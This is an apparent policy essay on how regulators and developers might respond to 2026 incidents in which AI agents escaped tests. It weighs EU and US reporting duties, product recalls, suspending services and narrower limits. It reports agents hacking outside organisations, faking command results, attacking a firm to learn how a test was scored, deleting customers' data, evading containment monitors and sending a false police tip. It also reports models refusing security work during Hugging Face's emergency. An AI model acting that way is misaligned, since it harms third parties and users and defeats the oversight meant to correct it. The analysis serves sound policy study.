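The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Hugging Face case again raises the question of whether compromised servers count as damaged property.

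The Act's code of practice is more specific. Companies sign it voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
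- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. If the July attack was a serious cybersecurity breach, as it seems to have been, OpenAI's first report would have been due on 25 July. No one would need to show deception or catastrophic risk. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it gained that power only on 2 August 2026, after the attack.

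The Act may not apply to the tests in which agents hacked outsiders, because it excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported that some lawyers think this exemption covers those tests.

Their argument is strong for the prototype that caused most of the damage, because OpenAI never meant to release it. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, because the exemption ends once a model is on the market. The Commission's guidelines also count a model's life from the start of its main training run, so some duties can apply while a company is still developing a model it plans to sell.

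The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose outside a laboratory. An escape fits that description poorly, even though OpenAI's agents were on the open internet. A stronger argument against OpenAI is that the legislators wanted to protect research, and that breaking into another company's servers was no part of its research. If the Commission or a court rejects that argument, a developer will owe fewer duties for its most capable internal models than for the weaker ones it sells.

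### The White House commitments and the demand for reports

The Trump administration has asked companies to accept similar duties without a law. AI executives signed a document on 29 September in which they accepted that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely, and set out "layers of controls and audits" that companies should implement. Trump said the industry would police itself.

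Three days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked a second Australian government agency, a week after disclosing the first hack, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, told the network that self-regulation by large technology companies had been "a proven failure". She compared the AI leaders' "constitution" to social media companies' promises a decade ago and called on Congress to legislate. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, had warned at its hearing against relying on voluntary commitments that might prove to be "empty declarations".

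The Super Intelligence Force demanded reports and repairs on 9 October, five days after Trump announced its creation, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to Stanciuc. The demand is closer to a real duty than the September document because it covers notice and repair, which the state laws mostly leave out. But the published warning includes no deadline, penalty or definition of an incident. Trump also told the task force to keep America ahead in AI, which could make it reluctant to punish the leading companies.

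Neither measure binds a company as a statute would. They may still have some effect, because the FTC could bring a deception claim or because the government is a large customer. That would depend on officials choosing to act, so a victim could not rely on it.

### Duties in the federal bills

Several bills in Congress would go further, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. The most modest, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would give NIST a year to write standards. These would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Sabin also describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that would have the FTC set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. A shopkeeper who cannot judge an agent's security herself might benefit more from Warner's approach than from a technical standard.

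Three larger proposals concern the developers of frontier models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and that none would override stronger state laws.

Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make companies accept government evaluators inside their organizations. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

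Approval before release would not have caught the July attack, because the main model was never going to be released. If evaluators inside OpenAI had been told that staff were restarting a hacking test two days after agents took over one of the company's systems, they might have asked why. Arnold and Llerena argue for a general shift from rules about release to rules that let the government see what companies do with models they keep to themselves.

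### Large firms, outdated rules and the effect on testing

Critics say that such duties favour large companies. A compliance cost of $3 million a year would be 3% of revenue for a company that earns $100 million but only 0.03% for one that earns $10 billion. OpenAI added to this suspicion in August when it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*; Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Some backers of the Stop Rogue AI Act, such as Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and could profit from new standards.

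The state laws mostly avoid this problem by reserving their costliest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but this leaves out the software firm that sold the bookshop its agent. A sensible compromise would be to require a few cheap measures from everyone, such as backups and logs, and audits only from the largest developers.

The worry that rules will go out of date is better founded. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits leaves people exposed. The paper defends SB 53 as a way out, because companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for the state to check. This keeps the rules flexible, but it lets companies set much of their own standard and depends on them publishing what they promised. The Midas Project, a watchdog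 group, says that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments for its latest models, including for loss of control, and may have broken the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

SB 53's definition of an incident became outdated within ten months of passage. The law orders a yearly review of which models and developers it should cover, but not of what counts as a critical safety incident. New York did better by letting its new state office write further reporting rules, including on what developers must disclose after an incident (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

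Reporting duties could also discourage companies from looking for problems. If Anthropic had never searched its records, it would have had nothing to report under a law whose deadline starts at discovery. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company could not escape its duties by skipping the assessments or doing them badly. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and send a brief notice first if a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. However, an anonymous report does not help the victim, so companies would need a separate duty to notify the people affected.

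A containment rule that banned tests with reduced safeguards could do more damage, because developers use those tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. A regulator could instead let developers remove a model's filters only while someone is monitoring the test and can stop it.

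## The case for suspending a service after a loss of control

*We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) urges the Trump administration to impose a temporary recall, keeping the agents off the market until someone can fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, made the appeal on 10 October 2026, just after the New York Times reported a new incident involving Anthropic's agents. Rules on monitoring and logging, by contrast, let a company keep its agents running while it improves them.

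Six weeks earlier he had asked for much less. On 31 August he told PBS (Brangham and Norris, *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*) that OpenAI had neglected basic monitoring, and he called for evolving industry standards backed by criminal liability. The same kind of incident at Anthropic then convinced him that the whole current generation of agents was untrustworthy. But Anthropic had already admitted three break-ins in July, so the October case was less of a turning point than he suggests.

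Marcus does not define "open-ended" or explain how anyone would know the agents had been fixed. An agent that can use any website to reach a user's goal would presumably count, while one that only looks up orders in a shop's own database would not. His recall applies to products on the market. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never for sale, so a recall would have left it running.

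### What others want to stop

Most others who called for a halt wanted to stop the development of new models. Sanders (2026), an independent senator from Vermont, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 10 August and told them to "pause AI development", but did not say for how long or which work should stop. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on 3 September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and repeated his demand for a pause. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to block the development of models without independent oversight.

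Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project, a research group, wants all AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to press ahead, the group would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. It is mainly concerned about superintelligence and would want a pause even if no agent had ever broken into Hugging Face.

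Other proposals do not call for a halt. More than 1,300 technology employees signed a letter asking governments to regulate the pace and safety of AI development, according to TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026). According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), the Stop Rogue AI Act would produce standards for shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. An organisation could follow such standards by stopping one agent while the model behind it stayed on sale.

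A pause in development might have prevented the Hugging Face attack but would have left the agent that wiped PocketOS's database on the market. Marcus's recall would probably have protected PocketOS but not Hugging Face.

### The right to expose others to a danger

Sanders told the companies to stop building "machines that humans cannot control". The moral argument behind this demand also supports suspending a service:

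1. People have a right not to be put in serious danger by others without a good reason.
2. A company respects that right only if it can keep the dangers of its product within acceptable limits.
3. A loss of control shows that the company cannot do this.
4. The company must therefore stop running the product until it can.

David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI, supplies some evidence for the third premise. In an interview that Marcus quotes, he said that OpenAI and its competitors still operate too much like start-ups, and that their internal controls fall far short of what people expect of a nuclear plant. Robinson describes himself as a writer, not a scientist, but he was talking about how the company worked, which he had seen firsthand.

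A critic can reply that the argument would ban too much. If an operator loses control whenever an agent acts against its operator's intention and nobody notices for a while, then hospitals and railways regularly lose control of their employees too. Nobody closes a railway because a signalman ignored an instruction. Drivers also endanger pedestrians every day without asking for their consent.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Most pedestrians benefit from road traffic because they also travel by road or buy goods that arrive by road. The moderator of the German wiki got nothing in return for cleaning up after OpenAI's agents, and posed no comparable risk to OpenAI. The florist is a harder case, because she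 may soon use an agent in her own shop. The argument for suspension is therefore stronger for a dangerous private test than for a service that millions of people use.

### Many copies of one model

A developer runs copies of the same model, with identical weights, for all its customers at once. If training has given the model a tendency to delete things without asking, every copy has that tendency. Supporters of suspension conclude that an incident involving one agent is a reason to stop them all.

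The main argument for suspending a service is that if one copy of a model has a fault, the other copies probably have it too. Suppose 2% of human technicians would wipe a shared data store without permission. A manager who catches one doing so still has reason to expect that only about 2% of the others would. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has this fault. Before any incident, the average risk is the same. But once one copy wipes a data store, the manager should expect most other copies to do the same in the same situation.

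The Hugging Face attack fits this pattern. According to Techdirt, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had expected to find that a few agents had escaped, but she found that hundreds had joined the attack.

However, copies with the same weights do not always act alike. Some agents in the July test read the message board and refused to take part. Ying and colleagues eliminated unauthorised actions in one set of tasks just by restoring the rules the model had lost. An agent with clear rules and narrow permissions may be safe even if another copy of the model is dangerous in a hacking test.

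Supporters of suspension reply that the developer does not know which situations trigger the fault, and that millions of users will put the service in many situations nobody tested. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a small part in the July attack, also deleted customers' files outside hacking tests, according to its users.

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke into outside systems even though they have different weights, probably because the companies train their models in similar ways and made similar mistakes in testing them. If so, suspending one company's service could send its customers to a competitor whose model has much the same fault. Marcus avoids this problem by asking for a recall across the industry.

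### How bad the next incident could be

The Hugging Face attack did limited damage, but Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI's agents went where they expected to find information about the test, not to a target OpenAI had chosen for its ability to cope with an attack. Until a company understands what leads its agents to a target, it cannot promise that the next victim will recover so easily. The cautious choice is to suspend the service until the company knows the cause, because it can restart the service later but cannot reverse a death.

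A series of mild incidents is limited evidence that severe ones are rare. If *n* incidents in a row have been mild, we can be 95% confident only that the share of severe ones is below about 3/*n*. Even if all 26 incidents METR documented were mild and typical of what agents do, as many as about one in nine future incidents could be severe. The true uncertainty is larger because companies chose most of what METR could see.

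The most serious problem with this argument is that the suspension might never end. Engineers cannot read a model's reasons in its weights, so a rule that kept a service offline until they knew exactly why an agent chose a particular victim could amount to a shutdown.

Supporters can avoid this by setting a weaker condition for restarting the service. A city can reopen a cracked bridge with a weight limit before engineers agree on why it cracked. A developer could restart its service once it had shown that it could limit the harm, for instance by detecting and stopping an agent that left its permitted systems. OpenAI might have met that condition within weeks, if it is right about what its improved monitoring would have caught. But monitoring would not have been enough for PocketOS, because the agent deleted its database within seconds. For an agent like that, the condition would have to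 be a limit on what it can delete.

### Whether lost revenue makes a company look harder

Suspension could also lead a company to spend more on finding the cause. Suppose a developer earns $36.5 billion a year from a service, or $100 million a day. If the service is offline, spending an extra $50 million to finish the investigation a week sooner saves $700 million in revenue. If the service is still running, the same $50 million mostly protects other people, whose losses the company may never have to pay, and fines under California's SB 53 are tiny compared with the revenue lost in a suspension.

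But the company would be looking for an explanation that got its service back online, which might not be the right one. It would also have a strong reason to hide the next incident. OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki until outside researchers exposed it, even though disclosure didn't threaten anything as serious as a suspension.

Supporters of suspension could answer that outside investigators should decide when the service restarts, and that companies should face a longer suspension for concealing an incident. That threat would deter concealment less when the only evidence of an incident was in the developer's own records.

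There is little evidence that losing sales would have improved the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI published its technical report five weeks after admitting the attack, while its products stayed available. But its largest planned training run was on hold at the time, so it already had a commercial reason to hurry.

### What a product recall requires

Marcus's comparison with cars is useful because American law on car recalls is detailed. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify the regulator within five working days and tell the owners. It must also repair the cars free of charge, replace them or refund the owners. The regulator can also order a recall.

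One part of this law helps Marcus. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in ordinary use can prove a defect, even if the regulator does not identify the engineering cause. By that standard, a regulator could use the number of unauthorised deletions to prove a defect without explaining what went wrong in a model's weights.

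Another part of the recall comparison fits his proposal less well, because most recalls leave cars on the road. Dealers cannot sell an unrepaired new car, but owners usually keep driving theirs until a garage can fix it. Removing every agent from use would be more like the "do not drive" warnings carmakers issue for the most dangerous defects. Brakes that might fail could justify such a warning, so the comparison depends more on how severe the fault is than on the word "recall".

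| What a recall needs | A car with defective brakes | An AI agent that takes unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| An identified defect | Engineers can record the failures and usually find the faulty part | The developer can count the failures but often cannot locate the cause in the model |
| A way to reach every unit | The maker traces owners, some of whom never respond | The developer can change every copy on its own computers at once, but cannot reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model |
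| A remedy | A garage replaces the part | Retraining, tighter permissions or approval steps may reduce the failures |
| A way to verify the remedy | A mechanic measures whether the car stops | The developer tests a sample of tasks, which may not resemble what customers will do |

Verification is the hardest requirement to meet. A developer would need about three million test tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that its agent makes fewer than one unauthorised deletion per million tasks. A large developer could automate that many, but the tasks would have to resemble real work. Unlike brakes in an inspection, an agent can also try to cheat on its tests. OpenAI's agents faked command results and attacked another company to learn how a test was scored.

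A developer can meet all the requirements for some faults. In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, the defect was that an agent's summaries left out prohibitions, the remedy was to restore them, and the researchers measured the result. A regulator could suspend a product with that fault and know when to let it return. Marcus describes a broader fault, that agents cannot be trusted to understand or respect limits, and no developer has a test that would show it had fixed that.

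### What developers have promised about pausing

Sanders based his demand partly on the companies' own statements. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models or delay new ones whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. Meta said in 2025 that it would stop developing a model that reached a critical level of risk if it could not reduce that risk. OpenAI said the same year that it would "halt further development" at a critical level of capability until it had strong safeguards.

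These promises concern new models. None commits a company to taking a running service offline after an agent hurts someone, so they would not have required anything like Marcus's recall.

TechSpot reported that in early August OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because the model had "critical" hacking abilities, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused work over such risks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the day Senator Bernie Sanders announced his bill. In a statement on the bill, his office accused all three companies of taking no meaningful steps to keep their promises. That seems too harsh, because OpenAI did hold back a model, although it decided for itself when the safeguards were strong enough.

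Anthropic originally made the clearest promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. It dropped this unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026, in a new version of its policy on catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes pausing as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches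 its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic has retained two conditional promises about its most capable models. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while the lead lasts. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Both conditions depend on what Anthropic knows about other companies' models, and according to the policy, Anthropic will often have to use its own judgement.

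Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Anthropic's reasoning is easier to defend for a long pause in training than for a suspension after an incident. If its agents have broken into three organisations, stopping them protects a fourth, whatever OpenAI does. The reasoning would apply to a suspension only if customers moved to a more dangerous competitor. A rule that covered every company would largely remove that problem, and Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge the safety of all leading developers.

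Anthropic has since paused more often than its policy clearly requires. International Business Times reported on 1 September that Anthropic was pausing some training and evaluations after noticing unauthorised actions by agents. Later that month, the company's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up.

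At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that attributes the delay to a wish for better security and alignment and denies that any incident caused it. According to Lifland, Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

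### The Center for AI Safety's statement

Twelve days before that announcement, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), publicly attacking Anthropic's record. The statement accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center, in announcing the statement, cited the pause commitments that Anthropic dropped in February.

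The signatories include Marcus, the leaders of the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Some people who want AI built as fast as possible also signed, which may be why the statement includes no call for a suspension, a recall or a pause. The signatories also claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", which is unfair because the company published the new policy and explained the change.

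The timing of the statement may matter more to the case for suspension than its wording. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time the next day, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are allowed to weigh safety against profit. But taking its main product offline would now also cost outside shareholders money, so it is riskier to rely on the company to suspend it voluntarily.

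## The case for keeping the service running with narrower limits

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training and testing in 2026, but neither took its public service offline in response to the incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI kept working on products for customers during a two-week pause in parts of its training. Defenders of this approach think a company should stop whatever failed and keep the rest running.

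### Incidents that began in tests

Most of the known break-ins happened during tests, so taking the public service offline would not have prevented them, as both developers point out. OpenAI stresses that the Hugging Face attack did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs broke into real organisations, or about one in 23,500, and that four of those six hit the same organisation. All six ran without the filters and monitoring that customers' versions have, and Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked what the models did.

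The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic then widened its search and found four incidents in which a model reached the internet when it was supposed to be cut off from it. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The count leaves out other ways an agent can do harm. For example, a Claude model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police through their website, according to Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

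The best reply is that public models have done damage too. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack, and users say it deleted their files. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database ran on a model that anyone could buy. A filter against hacking would probably not have prevented these deletions, because deleting a file is an ordinary request.

Misbehavior in tests and in public service may also share a cause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the company's incidents partly to the models' reasoning, which led them to treat real systems as simulated, and to their willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic suspects that flawed training exercises contributed, especially those a model could pass only by cheating. To check, its researchers trained a model on 80 exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test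 environment and attacked other companies' systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations.

If the fault comes from training, customers may receive a milder version of it, so it is less reassuring that the worst incidents happened in tests. But suspending the service would not repair the training. In April, without cutting off its customers, Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them, and put those back only after fixing them.

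### Hospitals, firms and security teams that depend on the service

A suspension would also hurt people who had no part in the incident. If a hospital uses an agent to sort 600 referral letters a day and the agent goes offline on a Monday, staff have to read the letters themselves, and a patient with an urgent problem may wait until Thursday for someone to notice. Probably nobody would count that delay as a harm caused by the suspension.

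The best real example is Hugging Face, which used language models to pick out the intrusion from its many daily security alerts, then had agents work through the records of the attack. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. But first it had to find a model that would do the work. The models that refused much of it were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*.

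The refusals affected Hugging Face much as a suspension would have, because it lost a service during an emergency. Willison considers the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in a comment that OpenAI published with its first statement.

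However, Hugging Face managed without those models. It advises other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack happens. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The hospital similarly needs a plan for days when its agent is unavailable, because any online service can fail. Reading a log does not require open access to the internet, so Marcus's recall of open-ended agents might not have affected this kind of work.

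A regulator could also exempt security teams from a suspension. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work. PromptArmor, which sells security products, doubts that such programmes solve the problem. Anthropic's version does not cover Fable 5, and anyone using that model must let Anthropic log their exchanges and have staff or other people review them. Attack records can contain passwords and customers' details, which many organisations would be unwilling to share. An exemption would therefore help only if the regulator and the defenders had settled its terms before the emergency.

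### Whether companies would disclose less

A company that expects to lose its service for admitting an incident has a good reason not to look for one. In July, OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had gone public, and it identified all three of its intrusions by the second day. If OpenAI had lost its public service after its admission, Anthropic's managers would have known that reviewing their own records put their service at risk.

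American aviation has followed this principle since 1976, when NASA began running a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation staff. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, as long as the violation did not involve a crime or an accident. Anthropic similarly called its own review consistent with a "blameless postmortem culture".

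The comparison with aviation also supports the case for allowing shutdowns. The pilot who reports avoids punishment, but the regulator can still ground the aircraft if the report reveals a dangerous fault. A law on AI agents could waive fines for a developer that reports promptly, while still letting a regulator stop the service if the danger continues. Developers would then have less reason to hide incidents, but they would still have some, because sales lost in a shutdown could cost them far more than a fine.

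Leniency does not guarantee disclosure, as OpenAI's silence about the German wiki showed. Still, the need for disclosure favours narrower measures, because a developer that might lose one tool for a month has much less reason to hide an incident than one that might lose its whole business.

### Where the users would go

Politicians who oppose a slowdown usually mention China. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). At Hawley's hearing, Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said that "we've got to continue to be competitive with AI" (Roll Call). Both were talking about AI policy in general, but a suspension raises the same worry, because customers who lose an American agent might move to a foreign one or to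 an open-weight model that nobody can switch off.

Hugging Face did this during its emergency when it turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). The choice attracted more attention than the attack, according to Fortune (2026). Smaller companies might find it harder to switch. In the comments under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a firm without expensive hardware could do the same, and another replied that four compact AI computers would be enough.

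Whatever replaces the service might be no safer. A Meta model has also broken into outside systems. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, left its test environment to look up answers.

Losing access can also do lasting damage to customers' trust. In June an American export-control order barred Anthropic from supplying its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign national (Fortune, 2026), and the company switched them off for everyone. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* describes renewed calls across Europe for AI that a foreign government cannot suddenly cut off.

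One answer to the argument about China is Marcus's industry-wide recall, but that would do nothing about downloaded models. A better answer is that the argument holds only if a faulty agent is an advantage, and a company does not become more competitive when its agent wipes its database.

When Fable 5 was withdrawn in June, Willison (2026) received an error message directing him to Opus 4.8. Customers have less reason to leave if they can still use another model from the same company. The argument about losing customers hardly applies to the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because that model had no customers.

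### Narrower measures, from mildest to most severe

A company has several options between doing nothing and suspending its service. The table ranks five of them by roughly how much customers would lose if the company applied them to its public service. It also lists the closest step each company took in 2026, usually inside its own laboratory.

| Measure | What customers would lose | OpenAI | Anthropic |
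|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a type of test | Nothing directly, though new models may arrive later | Blocked ExploitGym on 20 July | Stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, then resumed them with new monitoring |
| Require human approval for irreversible acts | Time, and some of the benefit of using an agent | Gave one internal model a monitor that pauses its work until the user decides | Built a filter for tests that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person |
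| Return to an earlier version | Recent improvements | – | Undid three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February |
| Remove internet access or a tool | Every task that needs it | Halted research runs that could run code or use tools with internet access, then restored them one by one | Asked outside testers to cut off the internet by default |
| Withdraw one model | That model, but not the others | Locked away the prototype | Switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, under the government's order |

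Customers noticed few of these measures, but OpenAI's limit on access to Astra's advanced hacking features did affect them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, attributes the limit to the growing potential for misuse.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company brought back a model it had paused for repeatedly getting around its limits. Staff had been using the model for tasks that take hours or days. OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that checks the whole course of a task, because a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to a result nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the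 ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. The first version of the monitor interrupted people too often, so OpenAI has been adjusting it since.

The companies have described the burden of these measures but have not put a dollar figure on it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises on unreleased models for several weeks. The largest disruption it reported came before the July disclosures, in a security drive that began in April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. None of these figures indicates what it would cost to withdraw an agent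 from paying customers.

The main weakness of narrow measures is that an agent may get around the new limit as it did the old one. That happened in July, the day after OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September, after two months of extra security work, an agent in training got past an internet restriction and reached a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the mechanism meant to stop the agent also failed.

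OpenAI first stopped that training run. It then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system again. Condon notes that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months and that the company expects to need more. OpenAI's response suggests that public services could also reasonably start with the mildest measure likely to work and move to a more severe one each time a limit fails.

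### An invented comparison of the options

Suppose an agent carries out 1 million tasks a day, and each task is worth $2 more to the customer than the next best way of doing it. One task in 100,000 harms somebody, and the average harm is $20,000. After a serious incident, the developer needs 20 days to find the cause.

During those 20 days the developer can suspend the service, require human approval for deletions and payments, or do nothing. Requiring approval would prevent 80% of the harm, but it would slow the agent down and reduce its value to customers by 5%.

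| Option | Value over 20 days | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | $40 million | $4 million | $36 million |
| Restriction | $38 million | $0.8 million | $37.2 million |
| Suspension | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Restriction is slightly better than no action, and both are far better than suspension. Suspension becomes better than no action when the chance of harm per task, multiplied by the average harm, is greater than the value of a task. With these figures, that happens when more than one task in 10,000 causes harm, which is ten times the assumed rate.

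Suspension is harder to justify when the developer can restrict the service instead. The restriction keeps $1.90 of value per task and leaves a fifth of the harm, so suspension is better only when 0.2 × *p* × $20,000 is greater than $1.90. This happens when more than about one task in 2,100 would cause harm without the restriction. If fewer than one task in 160,000 would cause harm, the approvals cost more than the harm they prevent.

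These break-even points are the same for any number of days, because value and harm both build up daily. But a wrong choice costs more the longer it lasts. In this example, each day of unnecessary suspension loses about $1.9 million compared with the restriction.

Anthropic's rate of one harmful run in 23,500 would fall in the range where restriction is best. But those runs were hacking tests without the usual safeguards, and neither company has published a comparable rate for its public service.

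Someone who believes strangers have a right not to be exposed to danger will object to the whole method, since it weighs a customer's $2 against a florist's lost records. The objection would be weaker if the developer had to compensate everyone its agent harmed, which would cost 20 cents a task at the assumed rate.

### A small chance of a very large harm

The example so far leaves out disasters. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance that the agent does $10 billion of damage during the 20 days, perhaps by shutting down equipment in many hospitals. The expected cost is 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million, which is more than the service is worth over the same period.

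| Option | Net benefit without the disaster | Expected cost of the disaster | Net benefit with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | $36 million | $50 million | –$14 million |
| Restriction that prevents 80% of disasters | $37.2 million | $10 million | $27.2 million |
| Restriction that prevents none | $37.2 million | $50 million | –$12.8 million |
| Suspension | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suspension is now better than no action, and would be at any chance of disaster above 0.36%. If restriction would prevent 80% of disasters, suspension is better than restriction only when the chance is above 1.86%. If restriction would prevent none, that threshold falls to about 0.37%. Human approval would catch a careless deletion but might do little to stop hundreds of agents from helping one another get around their limits.

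Nobody can measure a chance this small by testing. A 0.36% chance of a disaster over 20 million tasks is about one disaster in 5.6 billion tasks. To be 95% confident that the true rate was lower, a developer would need to run about 17 billion realistic test tasks without a disaster. People who disagree about suspension may therefore agree about every incident so far and differ only in their guesses about how likely a future disaster is.

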